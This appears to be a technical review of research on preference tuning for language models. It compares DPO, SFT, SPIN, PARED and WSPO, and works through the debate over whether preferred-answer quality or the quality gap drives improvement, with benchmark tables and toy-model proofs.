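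The bottom row is hard to reconcile with a strict version of their view. Training a model to prefer UltraFeedback's low answers over its worst ones more than doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, and produced over half the gain that the best preferred answers did. Geng and colleagues base their opposing case on gains like this. But on Open Assistant 2, every run lowered the IFEval score from its initial 74.3, and training on low answers over the worst ones lowered it most, to 66.5.

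### Holding the gap constant

Improving the preferred answer while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the gap between them, so the first experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback, varying the combination of preferred-answer quality and gap. They again measured quality by the reward model's score, where closer to zero is better.

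| Average score of preferred answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The results follow the first column. Better preferred answers add 8.7 points at a gap of about 3.5, and 7.1 at a gap of about 1.4. The first two rows use identical preferred answers, as do the next two, and within each pair the wider gap adds only 1.4 and 0.8 points respectively. These comparisons are the best evidence for Pan and colleagues' view because only the rejected answers differ. They also report larger effects of the gap, 4.6 and 3.0 points, but from datasets whose preferred answers also differ in quality.

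The experiment doesn't show what happens as the gap approaches zero, where the theory predicts that the model learns nothing, because the smallest average gap tested is 1.34. The reward-model score also isn't the only thing that matters about a preferred answer. In the first experiment, the preferred answers in best over high scored −0.93, about two points better than those in the top row here, yet the model trained on those pairs did barely better, at 33.6. The reason could be the narrower gap or the different mix of sources for the answers.

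It is also unclear what the score measures, because AlpacaEval 2 uses a model as judge, and that judge may have similar preferences to the reward model that sorted the answers. Pan and colleagues defend their use of the reward model with a comparison on 10,000 prompts where it and a general-purpose language model ranked the answers differently. DPO worked better with the reward model's selection. This suggests the reward model is useful for choosing data, but the comparison doesn't show whether people would agree with it about which answers are good.

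### Adding the model's own answers

Pan and colleagues next replaced 10% or 20% of the pairs with ones that include an on-policy answer, sampled from the model they were about to train. With high-quality preferred answers, replacing 10% raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4. With low-quality ones, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Replacing 20% brought no further gain in either case. They conclude that on-policy answers amplify the benefit of good preferred answers but can't make up for bad ones.

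The true gain in the low-quality case may be even smaller. The paper reports an average score of −4.18 for the preferred answers there, which puts them in the medium tier, but it uses the low-over-worst result of 25.8 as the baseline. Against the medium-over-worst result of 26.7, the gain would be 1.0.

Some of the larger gain may come from better preferred answers, because the paper describes its use of on-policy answers in two ways. The main text describes them as rejected answers. If so, changing a tenth of the rejected answers made more difference to the score than the entire range from high to worst in the first experiment, which would suggest that rejected answers matter a good deal when they come from the model itself. But the paper's algorithm samples eight answers, takes the best, and compares it with the existing preferred answer. If the model's answer scores higher, it becomes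 the preferred one and the old preferred answer becomes the rejected one.

Kim and colleagues deliberately used the model's own answers to improve the preferred answers. They started from the same Llama model and UltraFeedback data, and trained one model on the original pairs. For a second model, they replaced the preferred answers with the starting model's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. They then trained the second model further on its own best samples to produce a third. The second model beat the first 52.7% of the time, the third beat the second 52.1% of the time, and the third beat the first 58.6% of the time.

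These differences are modest, and the paper's table of win rates gives no margin of error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two smaller win rates would imply that the third model beats the first about 55% of the time, so at least some of the figures probably contain noise. The third model also had an extra round of training, which may account for part of its lead. Still, the direction of the differences fits Pan and colleagues' view, and nobody had to write a reference answer to achieve these results.

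To study answer quality without any spillover between similar answers, Kim and colleagues also analysed a toy problem. Each prompt is a list of numbers, each answer is a single number, and the right answer is a fixed linear function of the prompt. The model's answers scatter around its current estimate with variance $\sigma_0^2$. If a developer runs DPO to its minimum, uses the result as the next starting model and repeats this $t$ times, the error in the model's weights shrinks to a fraction

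$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

of its original size. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, about 5% of the error remains after one round and 1% after five. The proof requires that every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the data, which is the coverage condition again.

They then asked what happens if one answer in each pair is the best of several samples instead of a random one. When the model is far from the right answer, these better preferred answers strengthen the training signal and increase the curvature of the loss around its minimum, which speeds learning. The advantage is less clear close to the right answer, where their approximations imply at most three-quarters of the curvature that random sampling gives.

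### Why DPO can turn into imitation

Suppose a developer always uses the same set of good answers as the preferred ones and samples a new rejected answer from the model at every training step. Pan and colleagues show that this form of online DPO, in which training data come from the model as it changes, is nearly the same as SFT on the good answers.

The argument starts from the DPO gradient, in which the factor $\sigma(-u)$ sets the strength of the two pushes. For a small margin $u$ this factor is close to one half, so on average

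$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over pairs. Since the rejected answers come from the current model, their average push is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

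The probabilities always add up to 1, and no change of parameters can alter that total. Each rejected answer gives the model a push, but the pushes cancel over many samples. Only the push towards the preferred answers remains, and it is $\beta/2$ times the one that SFT would apply. A more careful expansion adds a weak pull back towards the starting model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\Bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Bigr) + \text{constant}$$

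The expansion replaces $\sigma(-u)$ with $1/2 - u/4$. At a margin of 0.5 this gives 0.375, close to the true value of 0.378. At a margin of 2 it gives 0 instead of 0.119. The equivalence therefore holds well early in training, when margins are small, and weakens once the model separates the two answers clearly.

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction by running both methods on the best answers from each dataset. On UltraFeedback, SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 37.6. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0. Online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons across five benchmarks, but always by less than two points.

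With data of this kind, the rejected answers give no protection on average, so errors in the preferred answers do about as much harm as they do under SFT. That is a sound reason to want accurate reference answers for such data.

The result doesn't extend to DPO in general. Ordinary DPO on best-over-worst pairs from UltraFeedback used the same preferred answers as the SFT run. The two scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 (36.5 and 35.8), but DPO did better on MMLU (64.8 against 61.6), IFEval (77.4 against 74.1) and TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions (62.2 against 57.1). So the model did learn something from the rejected answers when they came from a fixed set of bad ones.

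### SPIN: the reference against the model's own answer

Some methods always use a reference answer as the preferred one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs only the prompts and reference answers of an ordinary SFT dataset. In each round, the current model answers the prompts, and its answers become the rejected ones. Training then produces a new model that better separates the reference answers from the rejected ones. This new model generates the rejected answers for the next round.

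Chen and colleagues describe this as a game between two players, where one generates answers that resemble the references and the other tries to tell the two apart. Both players are versions of the same model. Zeng and colleagues show that the two players' updates reduce to a single loss, which is the DPO loss with the model at the start of the round, $\pi_t$, as the frozen copy. The important difference from ordinary DPO is that the reference is automatically preferred, without anyone comparing the answers.

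Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT, and used 50,000 examples from the same SFT dataset. More SFT on that dataset left the model's scores flat or lowered them, but SPIN improved them using reference answers from the same data. It raised the model's average on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 5.94 to 6.78. These results were comparable to those of a model trained with DPO on 62,000 additional preference pairs.

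SPIN stops improving once the model matches its references. Suppose $\pi_t$ has become identical to the distribution of reference answers, $\pi_{\text{data}}$. Then the preferred and rejected answers are draws from the same distribution, and any two answers are equally likely to appear in either order. Pan and colleagues' formula applies well here, because SPIN really does draw the two answers independently, and it gives

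$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

The ratio is 1 for every answer, so the best new model is the same as the old one. Individual pairs still change the model, but the changes average to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the method reaches its global optimum only at this point.

This limits SPIN's target to the quality of its references. It also makes SPIN risky where models already write better answers than the references, as they seem to in some translation and medical data, because SPIN still labels the model's answer as worse and trains the model away from it. One of the paper's examples is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer suggests buses, with the caveat that it has no current data, while the model's answer gives cars a 55% share. SPIN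 labels the reference as better regardless of which answer is more accurate. The references can have flaws, but they must be better than what the model already writes. A developer could filter out the poor ones first, but that would require a judge, which SPIN was designed to avoid.

### PARED: imitating features instead of wording

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, also compare reference answers with the model's own, but their method, PARED, doesn't train directly on the references' wording. It reduces each answer to eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model, the shares of several topics, and the length. A simple classifier learns to distinguish reference answers from the model's samples using only these numbers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answers that the classifier labels as references,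 and the classifier retrains on the model's newer answers as training continues.

A factual error in one reference answer has little effect on eight such numbers, so PARED should tolerate individual errors better than SFT does. For the same reason, PARED can't teach the model the facts in a reference answer.

Despite the title, AI models wrote all the reference answers. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 of them, half for adults and half for children, and Wiliński and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows how often another model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

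| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, reference preferred over the model's own answer | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reward for helpfulness and harmlessness only | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

The DPO results count against the view that good preferred answers are sufficient. GPT-5.1's answers were presumably much better than those of a small Qwen model, and SFT on them worked very well. DPO with the same answers as the preferred ones did not detectably improve the original model. Pan and colleagues' equivalence with SFT doesn't cover this case, because the rejected answers were saved samples rather than fresh ones. As the model changes, the pushes from old samples no longer cancel, and the model can reduce the loss by making those samples ever less likely without getting much better at writing the references. This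 is a guess about why DPO failed, and poorly chosen settings could also be the cause. DPO did help a little after SFT had brought the model closer to the references.

PARED's lead over DPO after SFT is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. With only 500 reference answers, PARED after SFT reached 65.5%, against 57.9% for SFT alone. But on a Gemma model from Google, PARED after SFT reached 61.8%, while simply rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness reached 75.9%.

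Retraining the classifier was important. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it after its initial training, the SFT-trained model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, because longer answers earned more reward. The frozen classifier came to rate the model's answers as more reference-like than the references themselves. The win rate was 58.1%, compared with 85.8% when the classifier kept learning.

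PARED has much the same limit as SPIN. As the model's answers become more like the references, the classifier has fewer differences to detect, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the training signal weakens by construction. To improve the model further, a developer needs better references or a judge that can recognise when the model's answer is better than the reference.

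## The view that a difference in quality is enough

Pan and colleagues trained a model to prefer UltraFeedback's low-rated answers over its worst ones, and the model's AlpacaEval 2 score more than doubled. Geng and colleagues suggest that such gains are possible because the difference between the rejected and preferred answers gives a direction of improvement. A capable model may keep improving in that direction even if it already writes better than the preferred answer.

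### The delta learning hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the utility of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. It can stand for human preference or for anything else that a developer wants more of. For a given model $M$, the hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ that meet two conditions:

1. **Low absolute utility.** The preferred answer's utility is no higher than $M$'s current ability, so SFT on it makes $M$ worse or at best doesn't help.
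2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference tuning on the pair improves $M$ beyond $\mu(x,y_w)$.

If the first condition holds, any improvement makes $M$'s answers better than the preferred one. So a test has to show that SFT on the preferred answers doesn't improve $M$ and that preference tuning on the pairs does. For the Moon question, a model that already gives the mediocre answer would have to move towards the good one after being trained to prefer the mediocre answer to the bad one.

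Earlier work had suggested that a model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Geng and colleagues claimed in the abstract of a workshop version of their paper that models can improve by learning "solely from the relative quality difference". The full paper, published at the COLM conference in 2025, is more cautious because its experiments show that the preferred answer's quality still matters up to a point.

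### Answers from weaker models

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers from many models. Geng and colleagues removed every answer from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B. The highest-rated model left was Vicuna-33B, at 1091. They then trained two of Meta's Llama models, rated 1103 and 1176, on the remaining answers. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

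| Model | Before training | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT hurt instruction following most. The larger model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 24.9 to 8.9 and its IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9. DPO on pairs with the same preferred answers instead raised these scores to 26.3 and 81.1. But the larger model's overall gain from DPO is only 0.6 points, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

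The filter also removed the weak models' stronger competitors, but not every good answer. An 85-point lead on Chatbot Arena's scale means winning about 62% of comparisons, so people would still prefer Vicuna-33B's answer to the larger Llama's about 38% of the time. Since the preferred answer was the highest-scoring of several, some preferred answers must have been better than what Llama would have written. The first condition therefore holds on average but not for every pair. The data also still depended on GPT-4's judgement, because its scores determined which answer in each pair was preferred.

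### The model's own answers over a smaller model's

The next experiment avoids both problems. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. No preferred answer could be better than what the model already wrote, and no judge compared the answers.

DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. DPO improved seven of the eight benchmark scores, with IFEval accounting for half of the net gain. It lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 1.3 points. The researchers chose the training settings using only one of the eight benchmarks, GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems.

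A gain of 0.4 points would mean little on its own, but the researchers also ran a control with the labels reversed, training the model to prefer the smaller model's answers to its own. The average then fell to 63.2, which is 1.1 points lower than with the original labels. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so unless the difference is noise, it comes from which answers were labeled as preferred.

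Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal DPO model allows for this result. Here the starting model supplies the preferred answers, so $\pi_w = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the larger model already gives an answer a higher probability than the smaller model does, training raises that probability further, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the two models. This improves the larger model if the main difference is that it is right more often, but the formula would equally exaggerate a difference in style or a bad habit.

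### Three headings over two

Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold headings in an answer so that they could control it exactly. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with a fixed number of headings, checked the counts with a program, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. They then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts that asked for bold sections.

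| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred over 3 | 6.1 |

This is the clearest evidence for extrapolation. Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote, but training it to prefer three headings over two raised the number almost fourteenfold. Reversing the preference lowered the number, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed it, so the effect depends on the difference within the pair. No answer in the data had 80 headings. However, SFT can overshoot too, since SFT on answers with nine headings produced nearly 25.

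This was a great success by the definition of utility, but it ruined the answers. In the paper's example, the trained model put nearly every word in its own bold heading, and the text was partly incoherent. In every training pair, the preferred answer had more headings, so the model could keep reducing the loss by widening the margin, and no pair showed that an answer could have too many. A few pairs in which the preferred answer had six headings and the other had 80 might have supplied that information.

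Ordinary preference data has the same weakness, because the preferred and rejected answers differ in more than quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines this problem in data where one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. Suppose a feature such as a box around the final result appears in a share $p_w$ of the preferred answers and $p_l$ of the rejected ones, independently of each other. Someone who guesses the preferred answer from this feature alone, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, is right with probability

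$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_w - p_l}{2}$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time, even though it isn't based on quality. Such data can teach a model to add boxes. The differences may also cancel out across a whole dataset but remain large within one subject, such as mathematics, so a developer who checks only the overall shares could miss them.

Length is the most familiar example. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its model of that name, notes that larger models write longer answers, so pairs built from a large and a small model also favour length. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the preferred answers were instead shorter, averaging 709 tokens against 777 for the rejected ones, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A model trained on that dataset may have partly learned to avoid rambling.

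### Replacing the Tülu 3 data

The controlled experiments produced either small gains or a useless kind of improvement. For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute trained with a fully public recipe. Its developers collected about 271,000 prompts for the preference data and had strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answer them. GPT-4o scored the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. By Geng and colleagues' figures, the scoring alone cost roughly $10,000.

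In their replacement, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B generates every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B generates every rejected one, so no judge or large model is needed. After removing duplicate prompts, they had 264,806 pairs. Using the 3B model for the preferred answers cut the computation for data generation to about 6% of the original.

Some of these pairs contain a correct answer and an incorrect one. On a problem about handing out cupcakes, the 3B model counted everyone in the class and got the right answer, while the 1.5B model left out the teacher and the assistant. In other pairs, both answers are bad. When asked when humans first settled, the 3B model said that the first modern human settlement in Europe was in the Levant, which isn't in Europe. The 1.5B model wrote that there is no evidence of humans on the planet before the formation of the solar system. An annotator looking for a reference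 answer would reject both, but the 3B model's answer is plainly better.

The researchers used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu model before preference tuning. They also tried two other pairs of small models. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks, including the small models' own averages.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Average after DPO |
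|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset therefore matched the original, even though its preferred answers were noticeably worse. GPT-4o rated the 3B model's preferred answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the original ones. The weak dataset's lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that it is better, especially as the researchers, following the Tülu 3 team, kept the best of five random starts.

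The same approach raised the score of another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its original preference data. It also worked with SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model, where it raised the average by 5.2 points to 62.4.

The best dataset has a strength in math that the averages don't show. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred answers, scores 63.1 on MATH, a test of competition problems, whereas the starting model scored 31.2. Training raised the starting model's score to 42.6, but it may have improved in the ordinary way, by learning from a model that was better at math. AlpacaEval 2 gives better evidence of extrapolation, because training raised the score from 12.2 to 36.1 even though Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 17.8.

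The weakest dataset is a cleaner test because Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which wrote the preferred answers, scores 11.4 points lower on average than the starting model. It scores 66.2 on GSM8K, yet training the starting model to prefer its answers to the 0.5B model's raised the starting model's score from 76.0 to 79.8. On TruthfulQA, the 1.5B model scores 46.5, and the starting model improved from 46.8 to 52.1. However, about two-fifths of the overall gain came from MATH, where the 1.5B model was again better than the starting model.

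The comparison with SFT is also hard to interpret. In the paper's opening example, preference tuning that favored Llama 3.2 3B's answers over the 1B model's raised the GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5. *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides by Geng and Lambert (2026), reports that SFT on the weak data lowered it to 46.4. But Llama 3.2 3B itself scores 75.7, and imitating a model that is about as good at these problems shouldn't lower the score by 30 points. Something other than the quality of the answers probably caused much of the drop, such as a change of format or too much training.

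The replacement also removes strong models only from the preference tuning stage. People and stronger models such as GPT-4o had written some of the answers used in the earlier SFT stage. The experiment shows that preference tuning can work without excellent answers, but not that the whole of training can.

### How wide a gap, and how good an answer

Geng and colleagues next varied the quality gap between the two answers and the quality of the preferred one. Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairings of a larger model with a smaller one. For each pairing, they built a dataset of 100,000 prompts and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. To estimate the average quality gap, they had GPT-4o rate 10,000 answers from each model from 1 to 5.

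Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Both it and the 3B-over-1.5B data had gaps above 0.55, which would explain why they did equally well. The 1.5B-over-0.5B dataset did worse than its gap would predict, which the researchers attributed to its preferred answers being far below the starting model's level.

They also compared the best DPO result for each model that wrote preferred answers with SFT on that model's answers. SFT helped only when the model writing the answers was better than the starting model, and the gain grew with that model's quality. DPO helped even when the weakest model wrote the preferred answers, but once those answers were about as good as the starting model's, improving them further added little to the gain. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the preferred ones gave a larger gain than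 SFT on the 72B model's answers, though the starting model had already been through SFT and may have had less left to gain from more of it.

Taking the best result for each writer favours the large models, since the 72B model is the preferred writer in six datasets and the 1.5B model in only one. The results level off despite this advantage, which makes the finding more convincing.

Pan and colleagues found the opposite, with scores rising steadily as the preferred answers improved. Both groups started from the Allen Institute's SFT version of Llama 3.1, so the starting model probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The results may differ because most of Pan and colleagues' preferred answers were worse than what the starting model would write, and in that range Geng and colleagues also find that quality matters. This remains a guess, because nobody has rated both sets of answers on one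 scale.

Two of the 21 pairings made the model worse than it was before training. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model, while the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. A developer who cares only about the preferred answer might have chosen these pairings first. Training made both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the starting model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

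Mislabelled pairs may have added to the problem. A 72B and a 32B model often write equally good answers, and when they do, the label shows little more than which model wrote each one. Pan and colleagues' best-over-high pairs also had excellent answers and a narrow gap in quality, but a reward model had ranked each pair individually, and those pairs worked well.

### Model size as a label

Preferring the larger model's answer is a crude rule, since the smaller model will sometimes write the better one. Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to relabel the pairs of answers from the 3B and 1.5B models, and it agreed with the rule 80.5% of the time. They compare this with an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. The comparison is loose because agreement depends on how much the answers differ in quality, and a pair with an obvious winner is easy for any judge.

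Training is a more useful test of the labels. The model averaged 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size rule, so changing the fifth of the labels that GPT-4o judged wrong brought no improvement. Much of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, where the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. The researchers think GPT-4o favoured long answers and that the benchmark's length correction then penalised the model for writing them.

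*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks the size rule against known correct answers instead of a judge's opinion. It covers seven pairs of models from the same family and two kinds of task. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, the rule picked it 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on tasks that required searching for information, but only 66.3% to 66.8% of the time on reasoning problems. These figures cover less than a quarter of the answer pairs. In most of the others, both answers were wrong, and nobody checked whether the larger model's answer was less wrong.

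In the same work, the method failed with a pair of models from ZeroSearch, a family trained for search. Training a stronger model to prefer the 7B model's answers over the 3B model's didn't improve it. So a larger model from the same family isn't always a useful source of preferred answers.

One reason may be that the average gap between two models is a poor guide to the gap within any particular pair of answers. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the difference in ability between the models that write the answers from the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. Geng and colleagues varied only the difference between models, so their plateau at 0.55 describes averages over whole datasets and doesn't give a minimum gap for an individual pair.

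### Safety

A larger model can be better on average but worse in one respect. In an appendix, Geng and colleagues tested whether their models refuse unsafe requests and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A higher score means a safer model.

| Training data | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 96.2 | 90.1 |
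| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |

The dataset that produced the best benchmark results also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. The researchers suspect this is because Qwen 2.5 3B, whose answers were preferred, resists jailbreaks less well than the 1.5B model (57.6 versus 71.1). Training on that preference might then make a model easier to jailbreak, and none of the eleven main benchmarks would detect the change.

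This can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model (80.5 against 74.4), but training a model to prefer its answers over the 1B model's still lowered the trained model's score by eight points. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score. The average quality gap was therefore a poor predictor of changes in safety. Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts, which all the datasets share, may rarely bring out differences in safety.

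### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues analyse a much simpler learning problem to see why the difference between two weak sources can be useful. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its correct label is 1 or 0, depending on which side of a boundary it falls. The boundary is at right angles to a direction $\theta^*$. A model is also a direction, and its error rate is its angle from $\theta^*$ divided by 180°, so a model at an angle of 36° is right 80% of the time.

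A student, $\theta_0$, learns from two teachers. The better teacher, $\theta_w$, supplies the preferred label for every input and the worse one, $\theta_l$, the rejected label, whichever of them is right. The loss raises the log-probability of the preferred label and lowers that of the rejected one, without the sigmoid weighting or the frozen model of DPO. For one input, a training step moves the student in the direction

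$$(y_w - y_l)\,x$$

This is zero when the teachers agree, so only their disagreements matter. Averaged over random inputs, each teacher's labels push along that teacher's own direction, and the student moves along the difference,

$$v = \theta_w - \theta_l$$

where both teachers have length 1. Write $\alpha_w$, $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_0$ for the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ that points towards the truth is $\alpha_w - \alpha_l$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second. It makes no difference whether both are worse than the student.

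The difference also has a sideways part, which comes from the teachers' mistakes and can turn the student away from the truth. The student improves at first if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle s_0, s_v \rangle > 0$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_v$ are the sideways parts of the student's direction and of $v$. Their inner product $\langle s_0, s_v \rangle$ is large and positive when the difference between the teachers points the same way as the student's existing error. The first term is the useful signal and the second is the noise. The signal shrinks as the student gets better, so good students are harder to improve.

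To illustrate the condition, suppose the truth is due north on a compass and the student points 36° east of it, which makes the student 80% accurate. The better teacher is 54° off and 70% accurate, and the worse one is 72° off and 60% accurate.

If both teachers err to the east, their mistakes largely cancel. The difference points 0.28 units north and 0.14 west, $\kappa$ is about 0.16, and the student improves. If the better teacher errs to the east and the worse one to the west, the difference points 0.28 units north but 1.76 east. $\kappa$ is then about −0.74, and training turns the student further east, away from the truth. The better teacher is equally accurate in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the rejected teacher shares its mistake, much as with the error about the Moon's orbit.

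Bad luck of this kind is common in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions two random sideways directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and the noise term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Geng and colleagues prove that in enough dimensions, most pairs of teachers with a gap between them will improve the student. For the accuracies in this example, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of pairs to work. The labels can also be quite poor. If the teachers' mistakes are unrelated, the preferred label is correct in only about 61% of the cases where they disagree.

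The guaranteed improvement can be very small. If all the mistakes in this example are at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, up from 80%. Training must also stop in time, because each step moves the student's direction closer to that of $v$, which is only 57% accurate. A student that trained indefinitely would end up worse than either teacher, so the theorem specifies how long to train. In the heading experiment, a real model failed in a similar way when a push that was useful at first continued for too long.

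The theorem is more useful for explaining how delta learning can work than for predicting its results in language models. It assumes the teachers' mistakes are random, but language models learn from much the same text and probably share many misconceptions. If the preferred model shares a misconception with the student and the rejected model doesn't, training on the pair reinforces the misconception, as in the second compass case. The theorem also assumes only two possible labels, so one of two disagreeing teachers must be right, but two language models can give different answers that are both wrong.

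The loss also differs from DPO's, which pushes less hard on a pair once the model clearly separates the two answers. This may make overshooting less severe with DPO. In the theorem, the improvement grows without limit as the gap between the teachers widens, but in the experiments with Qwen models it levelled off. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that tuning a language model is more complicated than their setup assumes.

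### Transferring a change from a weak model

A weak model can also supply a direction of improvement through the way its own probabilities change during training. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, first run DPO on a small model. They then train a larger model to change in the same way. For an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

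The first logarithm measures how much the answer's probability under the large model has changed from its starting value. The second measures how much DPO changed the answer's probability under the small model, from $\pi_{\text{before}}$ to $\pi_{\text{after}}$. At this stage the method, WSPO for short, needs only one answer per prompt to measure these changes.

The number $\gamma$ sets the size of the change. The loss is zero when the large model's log-probability has moved $1/\gamma$ times as much as the small model's. The main experiments use $\gamma = 0.1$, so if the small model's log-probability rises by 2, the target for the large model is a rise of 20. Unlike DPO on the heading pairs, this training has a definite target, and the loss rises again if the model overshoots it. In a simple test, Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small model for summaries of 20 to 30 tokens and transferred the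 change to a larger one. The larger model kept to that range about as well as a model of its size trained directly on the reward.

The table shows results on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with an early GPT-4's. All the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback.

| Large model | Before training | DPO | WSPO | Small model, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
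| Qwen2 7B, after SFT | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 | 0.9 → 2.6 |
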